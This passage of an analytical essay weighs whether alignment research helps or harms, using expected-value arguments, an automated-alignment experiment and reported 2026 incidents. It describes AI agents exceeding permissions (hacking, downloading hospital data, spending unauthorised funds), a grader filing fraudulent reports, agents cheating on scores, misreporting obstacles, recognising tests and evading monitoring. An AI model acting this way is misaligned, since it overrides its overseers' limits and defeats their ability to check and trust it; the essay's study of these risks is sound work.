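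The table assumes that each year of research is equally useful. One argument against slowing down, listed in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is that safety work may go best just before dangerous systems exist, when researchers have similar ones to study. If so, developers should get close to the danger and then stop, and a delay in 2027 could be worth less than a later one. But they could stop at the right moment only if governments had already prepared the means to make them stop. MIRI proposes that if there is too little political will for a halt, the best policy goal is for governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field.

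If no feasible amount of research could solve alignment, a temporary halt to AI development would only postpone the catastrophe, because ten years of research would fail just as three would. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence first, so that more capable people can solve it.

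## The case that alignment work can do harm

If alignment work can make a catastrophe more likely, deciding whether to do it requires knowing how likely it is to help and how likely it is to do harm. A doctor can reasonably give a dying patient a drug that probably won't work if it has no side effects. But if the drug sometimes kills patients who would have recovered, she needs to know how often it does that and how often it cures.

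A low chance of success shrinks the expected benefit of alignment work, but a large enough value at stake (V) can make up for that. If the graduate's work is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, though, a larger V increases the expected harm and gives her a stronger reason to stay away.

The possibility of harm also changes the outer columns of the payoff table, where working and refraining used to lead to the same future. If things would go well without more work, more work can only make them worse. In the earlier example, she gave "decided by effort" a probability of 10% and prevented 10 microdooms. Suppose she also gives "safe anyway" a probability of 60%, and thinks that in that case her work would have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Her work then adds 6 microdooms, so on balance it prevents only 4. Someone who is optimistic about alignment therefore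 has more reason to worry about this kind of harm than a pessimist, who thinks a good outcome is less likely to begin with.

If catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, her work could still bring it forward. Suppose 600 people working on AI risk together speed up AI by a month, an average of 1.2 hours each. If 8 billion people each die 1.2 hours sooner, they lose about 1.1 million years of life in total, equivalent to about 16,000 lives of 70 years. If she assigns the remaining 30% probability to catastrophe being unavoidable, the expected loss from her work is about 4,700 lives, which is small compared with the 80,000 lives that 10 microdooms represent. If AI will be safe whatever anyone does, the same speed-up does some good because people get its benefits sooner.

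### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures can do harm even when they work as intended. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because a fall from higher up may kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

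Their argument about AI has four premises:

- Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- Getting worse: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
- Comparison: we should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
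- Common decency: people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide safety measures for AI. The argument applies only where a safety measure lets something dangerous keep growing. It doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more dangerous over time.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of response. Optimists reject the premise of certain failure because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers reply that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. They add that near-perfect safety requires precision, and hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage at random. Using AI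 to provide the safety would still leave a risk, because even if its power to protect kept pace with its power to harm, a brief lapse would be enough for a disaster, and a later lapse would cause a larger one.

Others would soften the fall, for instance by limiting how far the damage from a failure can spread. Cappelen and colleagues think this runs into the same limits, since ripples from a rock thrown into a pond are easy to make and very hard to cancel. They concede that fixing handles to the cliff might be a good idea, because although the handles would help the climber go higher, she could also grab them as she fell.

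The remaining response is to consider every failure, not only the first. If a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and someone can save only the village, the first successful attack will be larger because it will be on the town. Saving the village is still obviously right. Similarly, if an AI catastrophe is inevitable, people might as well prevent the smaller disasters on the way. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be certain of a final catastrophe, since a superintelligence might ignore humans as humans mostly ignore ants, so a small disaster might prevent a larger one. They add that safety measures might attract investment and make the catastrophe happen sooner. They accept that the balance in this case is complicated.

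### Does the climber have to fall?

The premise that failure is certain is plausible if the risk never falls. With a 1% chance of failure every year, the chance of avoiding one for 500 years is less than 1%. But if people halved the risk each year, starting from 1%, the chance of never having a failure would be 98%. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that safety will improve so quickly, but they are far from conclusive.

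Their definition of failure also makes the premise easier to accept than it would be if failure meant extinction. Someone can be nearly sure that AI will one day cause an accident that kills 10,000 people and still think humanity will probably survive.

The comparison to climbing is also flawed because AI developers keep their chips, code and trained models after an accident, whereas a climber who falls has to start again from the ground. Unless people decide to stop, the next failure will probably involve a more powerful system. Withholding safety measures therefore protects people only if an early accident persuades them to stop or slow down.

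Suppose that without safety measures there is a small accident, which has a probability r of leading people to prevent a later catastrophe. With safety measures there is no small accident, and the measures have a probability p of preventing the catastrophe. If we leave out the harm to the accident's victims, which counts in favour of safety measures, the measures are better whenever p is greater than r. If the measures are certain not to prevent the catastrophe, p is zero, and almost any chance of learning from an accident makes them worse than having none. If p is 5%, the accident would need a better than 5% chance of averting the catastrophe for the measures to be worse.

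Nobody knows r. The containment escape that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 has not led to a halt, but it killed no one, and 10,000 deaths might have a very different effect. The graduate can't dismiss the argument, because even a small effect on accidents would be enough to undo her good work. If her research made an early accident less likely by one in 10,000, and such an accident had a 10% chance of averting a later catastrophe, she would lose 10 microdooms, which is everything her career was supposed to achieve.

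In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues address people who think safety work is rational even if it has very little chance of success. They reply that as AI becomes more powerful, success becomes less likely and the dangers grow. This is a good reply to someone who could stop AI from becoming more powerful by withholding safety work. It is much weaker against someone who expects AI to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe with or without her work, since she has little to lose by trying and failing.

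### Harm in practice

The comparison premise is most plausible for methods that make AI more useful as well as safer, because companies will use them to build and sell more AI. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment matters commercially as well as for safety, and describe four problems that could lead alignment efforts to increase large-scale risks. They advise governments and other institutions that serve the public to focus their support on alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

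The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the system to score well with that model. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017 as a step towards safer AI. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a small language model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money and competition into AI.

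Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that companies could have made products nearly as good by training models to imitate good answers, and that they would have adopted human feedback before long anyway. He also thought researchers needed a basic method like this before they could make progress on harder alignment problems. If they had held it back, he argued, people would have underestimated what AI could do, and progress might have been more sudden once they found out.

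His point about what companies would have done anyway is strong, but it reduces the benefit as well as the harm. If others would have developed the method a year later, then both the commercial boom and the safety research that builds on the method came about a year earlier because of his team. Whether that was good depends on which of the two gained more from the extra year, and nobody has measured that.

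Alignment work can also reassure people when it shouldn't. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball by hovering between the ball and the camera. The researchers reported this and fixed it by adding lines that helped people judge depth. The same problem can occur with language models. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming questions. Training with human feedback made the model more convincing but not more accurate, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programming ones. Developers of such methods can reply, as Christiano does, that researchers have to use simple methods before they can improve on them. That is a good reason to study the method in a laboratory, but not to trust it in a product.

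Even a fairly good safety test can do harm if people trust it too much. Suppose a company has 100 AI systems, 10 of which are dangerous. Without a test, the company is nervous and releases only 10, chosen at random, and on average one of them is dangerous. Researchers then give it a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and passes all the safe ones. The company releases every system that passes, which means 90 safe ones and two dangerous ones. Each released system is now less likely to be dangerous, but twice as many dangerous systems are in use.

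Finally, a project can draw attention away from better work. Many researchers who study the inner workings of AI models took up sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler tools did better at detecting harmful requests, particularly requests unlike those in the training data. The team decided to spend less time on sparse autoencoders, though it said they were useful for exploring what a model has learned.

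This episode is weaker evidence of harm than the other two. Researchers often have to try a method to learn that it falls short, and nobody knows what they would have done instead. But a graduate who publishes an exciting result may attract ten people who would otherwise have done something more useful, and the field then loses more than she contributes.

### How the chance of harm reduces the expected benefit

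The graduate can put these worries into her calculation. Let s now stand for the probability that her work helps, and suppose that it otherwise does an equal amount of harm. If the size of the effect is d, its expected value is

**sd − (1 − s)d = (2s − 1)d**

The table shows how this changes the impact of a career that would prevent 10 microdooms if it were certain to help. It counts only the 8 billion people alive today.

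| Chance that the work helps | Factor (2s − 1) | Microdooms prevented | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 | 80,000 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 8 | 64,000 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 4 | 32,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | −2 | −16,000 |

If the harm would be larger than the benefit, she needs to be more confident that her work will help. If the harm would be three times as large, for example, the work is worth doing only if the chance that it helps is above 75%.

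The work may also have no effect either way. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, presents a scenario in which a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 55% chance of reducing it. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the project is worth only 2% of what it would be if it were sure to help. Raising the 55% to 65% would triple its value, while getting the same gain by raising the chance of any effect would mean going from 20% to 60%. Time spent finding out whether a project helps or harms can therefore be worth more than time spent making it more likely to have an effect. Clatterbuck assumes that a bad effect would be smaller than a good one, which makes the project look somewhat better than it does here.

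Rethink Priorities, where Clatterbuck works, allowed for this kind of harm in a 2023 model that compares charitable causes. By default, AI projects in the model had a "nontrivial chance" of raising the risk they were meant to reduce. Users reported that the default settings gave a very large alignment project a 97.3% chance of having no effect and, if it had an effect, a 70% chance that the effect was good. A bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. With those figures, the project's expected value is 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6% of the value of certain success. A member of the Rethink Priorities team warned that the defaults "should be taken lightly", because the developers had concentrated on building a general tool.

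The model's results were also unstable. When it allowed for a long future, the estimated value of work on existential risk changed between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 simulations. The estimate stabilized only with billions of simulations.

A newer model has a similar problem. In March 2026 data described in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, the score of an AI fund changes sign when donors discount the most optimistic outcomes:

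| Fund | Score with all outcomes counted in full | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.1 × 10^30 | −27 × 10^30 |
| Biosecurity | 11.2 × 10^30 | −0.5 × 10^30 |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The discount starts at the 97.5th percentile of simulated outcomes and reduces an outcome's weight to 1% by the 99th percentile and to zero by the 99.9th. The AI fund's positive score therefore comes from the best few per cent of its simulations.

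This way of scoring discounts the best outcomes but counts the worst in full, which lowers the score of any gamble with large gains and losses. For example, a project with a 2% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 1,000 saves 10 lives in expectation, but someone who ignores the best 2% of outcomes will expect it to kill 10. Donors therefore shouldn't conclude from the scores that the fund does harm, but the scores do show that the positive estimate has little support from evidence about the most likely results.

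Risk aversion can also turn people against such projects. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a safer existential-risk project with one that could achieve more but was more likely to backfire. Under two of its rules for people who dislike making no difference or doing harm, even slight risk aversion made the riskier project worse than doing nothing. As the flood example showed, a person who cares about the world has no reason to worry about her own record. But she may want to avoid the worst outcomes for humanity. Clatterbuck points out that this is also a reason to avoid projects that could backfire, because they make those outcomes more likely.

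### When no probability seems justified

All of these calculations need a value for s. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can justify one, a problem they call cluelessness.

In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves separated a harmless kind of cluelessness about the effects of our actions from a troubling one. Helping a stranger across the road might delay a driver and so change who is born centuries later. But it is as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth as to cause one, so a person can ignore such effects. The troubling kind arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no principled way to weigh them. Alignment work seems to be of this kind, because better methods make AI systems both easier to control and easier to sell, and there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out.

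The graduate might use a range of probabilities for s instead of a single figure. If she thinks s could reasonably be anything from 40% to 80%, the expected effect of her career ranges from causing 2 microdooms to preventing 6. Andreas Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness* considers the rule that an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range. By this rule, she may take the alignment job or refuse it. Her options aren't tied, because any small bonus would break a tie. If the job came with a bonus worth one more microdoom prevented, the range would still run from causing 1 microdoom to preventing 7, and she could still choose either option.

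Mogensen argued that the same rule might not even require donors to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children, once they consider all the indirect effects of their gifts. Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a series of essays from 2025, arguing that people are unaware of many ways their actions could affect the far future and understand others only vaguely. He concludes that adding up all the consequences gives impartial altruists no reason to favour one strategy over another, including work on AI risk.

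One reply is that the graduate has to choose something, so she should use her best guess. If someone made her bet on whether a project would help, she would have to name odds, which she could also use to choose a job. DiGiovanni objects that naming a number under pressure gives her no evidence for it. The objection is strong when the number is close to 50%. Two equally careful people might say 45% and 60%, and so disagree about whether the career causes 1 microdoom or prevents 2.

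Another reply is to set aside the effects people are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* lets donors do this by choosing a weight between 0 and 1 for each of six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead. A donor who has no idea whether a fund's distant effects are good or bad can give them a weight of 0. This works well for malaria nets, whose near-term benefits are clear. It helps the graduate much less, because she doesn't know whether her work will make a catastrophe more or less likely even within the next ten years.

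Cluelessness also affects the graduate's other options. Malaria nets change population and economic growth, with unknown later effects, and Clatterbuck suggests that a pause in AI development could backfire if it let malicious groups get ahead. Unless the graduate can show that another option has clearer effects, cluelessness gives her no reason to prefer it to alignment research. She can still choose on other grounds, such as what she owes to people she can certainly help.

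The graduate may also narrow the range by choosing her project carefully. Clatterbuck guesses that work on governance and on testing AI systems carries little risk of backfiring, while designing systems that act more independently carries a lot. A test that gives false reassurance would be an exception. If she found a project for which every reasonable estimate of s lay between 55% and 80%, her career would prevent 1 to 6 microdooms. She could then say, without defending any single figure, that her career was better than doing nothing.

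## Evidence on how tractable alignment is

The graduate's test, etV > c, depends on e, the probability that more work can change the outcome. New evidence should change her estimate only if it is more likely in some of the three cases than in others. Suppose she starts with 30% on safe anyway, 40% on decided by effort and 30% on lost anyway. The table gives invented figures for how likely three findings are in each case, in the same order, and her updated probabilities after each finding.

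| Finding | Chance of seeing it in each case | Safe anyway | Decided by effort | Lost anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Current models behave well in ordinary tests | 95%, 90%, 85% | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| A method works on a system far more capable than its supervisors | 80%, 40%, 10% | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| Serious failures continue despite the best known methods | 10%, 50%, 60% | 7% | 49% | 44% |

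Good behaviour in ordinary tests hardly changes her view, because she expects it whichever case is true. The other findings change her view a lot. The encouraging ones slightly lower the probability that effort decides the outcome, and the discouraging ones raise it. Evidence that alignment is going well is therefore not necessarily a reason to work on it.

### Arguments that alignment is impossible

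A proof that nobody can align a very capable system would rule out the first two cases, at least for anyone who expects such systems to be built. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued for years that people cannot fully verify, predict or control advanced AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) collects results of this kind, which vary in rigour. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) found that earlier claims of uncontrollability lacked proofs.

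*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds on Rice's theorem, an accepted mathematical result from 1953. The theorem states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Safety is such a property, so there can be no universal safety checker.

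No algorithm can correctly determine whether every possible program is dangerous. For any calculation, someone could write a program that runs it and then deletes the user's files. That program is dangerous if the calculation finishes and harmless if it runs forever. An algorithm that could judge all such programs could therefore determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

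Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after its next change. Having another AI check doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a general system would itself be a general system that needed auditing.

These results rule out a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. Developers need much less, because they can choose which program to build. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, although the check might take impractically long. Developers could also use a checker that rejects some safe systems along with the dangerous ones, as many programming languages reject harmless code that they cannot prove free of certain errors. Or they could accept less than certainty. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*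 (2016) argues that complete verification is impossible even in theory, but accepts that more computation can raise the probability that a piece of software has no errors.

If a system can rewrite itself, developers could check each new version before running it, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita calls such measures sacrifices because they slow the system down or limit what it can become. A company in a race may be unwilling to accept those limits, but that wouldn't mean alignment is impossible.

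Rice's theorem also applies to the software in aircraft, which people fly in every day. The theorem is true whether current alignment methods are enough or nothing could work, so it should not change the graduate's probabilities.

Großmann's better argument against settling for "good enough" is that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. Suppose a system takes a billion important actions and any one failure would be fatal to humanity. To have a 90% chance of avoiding a fatal failure, the system must fail no more than about once in 10 billion actions, and testers would need tens of billions of trials to confirm a rate that low. If people can recover from nearly every failure, a far higher rate is tolerable. The reliability an aligned system needs therefore depends on how many of its mistakes are irreversible, which Rice's theorem does not address.

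### An experiment with automated researchers

Leike hopes to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tested part of this idea. The researchers gave AI agents ten known failures to fix in small language models, then tried the fixes on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

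| Failure | What the model does | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | New questions, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | New text-adventure games |
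| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise treats as false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | A different privacy regulation |
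| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | Games that reward unethical choices |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark questions.

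A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If training raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 91%, it has closed 85% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of them scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%. Sycophancy was harder to fix, and two runs of the full procedure closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The fixes still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also almost always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour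 and then judges the response.

The original models had two to seven billion parameters, so even a model 4.7 times as large was small by 2026 standards. But in week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures together.

The fixes may have made the model worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The score for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

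#### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had an average of two and a half years of experience, and all had published on the failure in question. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents had an advantage because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people could not test and improve their ideas. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents, but Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest.

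A more informative comparison is between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so on problems like these the agents did not need an experienced researcher to choose a direction for them. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

#### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

People can trust AI systems to align their successors only if a weaker system can align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

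This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, with Sonnet scoring 156 and Opus 158 on a general index. The early version had also already received some alignment training. And Sonnet was working to improve the same kind of Petri score that Chen and colleagues used to judge it, so the trial is weaker evidence of general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks. An earlier Anthropic experiment had a wider gap between supervisor and student, with a model of half a billion parameters supervising one of four billion. The agents found ways to recover 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise have lost, whereas two human researchers had recovered 23%. But both models were far less capable than the people running the experiment.

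#### Cheating

Some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent trained the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight it misdescribed a forbidden plan (a few did more than one of these). None of the 39 became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning. But it warns that later models may not.

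### Failures that nobody can measure

The agents succeeded by trying many methods and keeping those that scored well. Without a score, they could not have told the good methods from the bad. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, and dropped any benchmark on which the model already did too well or too badly for progress to show. The ten successes therefore all involved measurable failures, and are weaker evidence about other failures.

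They also found that improving a model on one benchmark did not produce a fix that carried over to others. The agents needed several different measures of the same failure, so one good test might not be enough for them to fix it.

The failures that worry researchers most may have no test. Some are too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have built a benchmark, but could become dangerous in more capable models. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so assessing each attempted fix would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure.

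Failures that a model can hide pose another problem. Suppose researchers try many methods of removing deception and keep the one after which their test detects the least. That method may make the model honest, or it may make the deception harder to detect, and the researchers can't tell which from the test score. The more methods they try, the more chances they have of finding one that only hides the deception.

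People can discover some unmeasured failures by watching others use the system. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI in which a reasoning model looks for signs in users' responses that something went wrong. This would help with failures that annoy users, but not with those that users never notice, or with one so serious that nobody gets a chance to correct it.

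### Incidents and monitoring in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an unreleased model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The most recent case bears directly on automated alignment research because a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

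Most of these systems were still in development or testing. No one can calculate a failure rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, which may have been very many. The cases are better evidence about what kind of failure occurs. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that an action might be unethical or beyond their permission, and took it anyway. During the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, one agent noted that the hack was outside its intended scope but continued because, in words quoted by Großmann, "task impossible, peers doing it". Training has failed to make such a system act on what it already knows about what people want, so it doesn't need a better explanation of what they want.

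The training may have encouraged the behaviour. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cited by Forlini, thinks automated graders probably rewarded earlier cheating that they failed to detect. If he is right, developers know what to fix, but they need graders that are better at detecting cheating. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and blocked live internet access during training and evaluation.

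Developers may not notice when their AI systems misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, weeks later. For three weeks from 21 July, two researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They studied its code and interviewed about a dozen staff, according to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026). They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the activity of OpenAI's more capable internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked.

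Newer models do better in some tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This improvement within months suggests that developers can fix a failure quickly once they know about it.

Good behaviour in tests would be stronger evidence of alignment if models could not tell when someone was testing them. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra, said the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. If a badly aligned model recognised no tests and misbehaved in half of them, its chance of passing 20 in a row would be about one in a million, so a perfect record would be excellent evidence of good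 alignment. If it instead recognised nine tests out of ten, behaved well in those, and misbehaved in half of the rest, it would pass all 20 about 36% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising tests. In both OpenAI's tests and the METR exercise, agents could sometimes evade monitoring. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, because alignment gets harder with each model and the tests become more misleading. This is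 plausible, but scores would also stay level if alignment methods were improving just fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority, but it knew of none that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This pattern is consistent with failures that come from an excessive drive to finish tasks, which training might correct, but also with agents not yet being capable enough to gain much from seeking power.

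### Surveys and forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023, before any of these incidents. It produced the 5% median for extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. When they asked other participants about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers must depend on the wording of the question.

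In the survey, 57% of respondents thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. But researchers have been solving those other problems quickly, so alignment could be harder than most of them and still be solvable.

Forecasters disagree even more. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, people with strong forecasting records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

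The newer judgements, such as Irving's figure of about 50%, come from organisations and individuals rather than large samples. In September 2026, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. These are informed opinions, but people who work on AI risk are more likely than others to think it serious.

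These figures, like the graduate's own 5%, don't show how much additional work would help. A more useful survey would ask each researcher to estimate the risk at the present level of effort and at ten times that level.

### What the mathematical proofs imply

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, went unproved for 167 years until AI helped prove it in November 2026. That month, Mowshowitz mentioned the announcement of a proof made with Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI systems also settled other long-open problems that year. Anyone who thinks alignment is hopeless because talented people have failed to solve it in two decades should therefore be less confident. AI may solve problems that look out of reach to the best human experts, and far more person-years went into the Riemann hypothesis than have gone into alignment.

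But nobody had to trust Claude in order to accept its proof. If a model offers a thousand false proofs and one correct one, Lean rejects the thousand whether the model was careless or dishonest. Suppose instead that a model offers a thousand plans for aligning its successor, of which ten are sound. Researchers have a test that passes every sound plan and 5% of the flawed ones. About 60 plans pass, but only ten of them are sound. Asking for another thousand plans would produce more candidates without making any of them more trustworthy.

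A better test would help, but it is hard to say exactly what it should establish. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a sentence and confirm that the Lean version means the same thing, but nobody knows how to write "this system will not cause a catastrophe" as a precise statement about a neural network. A failed proof also wastes only computer time, while using a failed alignment plan on a powerful system might be irreversible.

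Mathematical proof could help with parts of the problem. Engineers have proved that the core of one operating system meets its specification, and with AI, it could take much less work to produce such proofs for the software that confines or monitors a model. These proofs could lower the risk even without evidence that the model has good motives.

### Two readings of the evidence

An optimist can point out that agents now fix known failures cheaply, and that the fixes usually carry over to new tests and larger models. One model has also brought a slightly stronger one close to the standard of a released product. The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, and developers responded to them. If this continues, each generation of models could help align the next, as Leike hopes.

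A pessimist would say that all of these successes depend on tests that people can still score and that models increasingly recognise as tests. Developers took months to find many of the incidents, and one involved a grader, a role that automated alignment depends on. On this view, the methods remove the failures that people can see and leave others in place, so the results will look good until a system is capable enough for the remaining failures to matter.

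Both readings fit most of what has happened so far. To tell which is right, researchers need experiments in which somebody knows the correct answer but the people or agents being tested do not. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, failed. If automated researchers could find and remove such objectives, and kept doing so as models became more capable, the pessimistic reading would be much less convincing. The same would be true of the optimistic reading if their success rate fell with each generation.

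Researchers could also repeat the trial with Sonnet and Opus across wider gaps in capability. A gap of two points on an index is little evidence of how well people could supervise a system far more capable than they are. Success across gaps of 10 and then 20 points would be evidence about that problem. They could also check whether the fixes last through heavy further training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

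Finally, companies could publish how often their agents overstep their authority per million real tasks, and outsiders could confirm how much of the agents' activity the companies monitor. If that rate fell along with the rate in tests, the tests would deserve more trust. If models kept improving in tests while the rate in real use stayed the same, the graduate should lower the probability of "safe anyway", and most of the reassuring results from 2026 would be weak evidence.

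## Returns to extra effort when the difficulty is unknown

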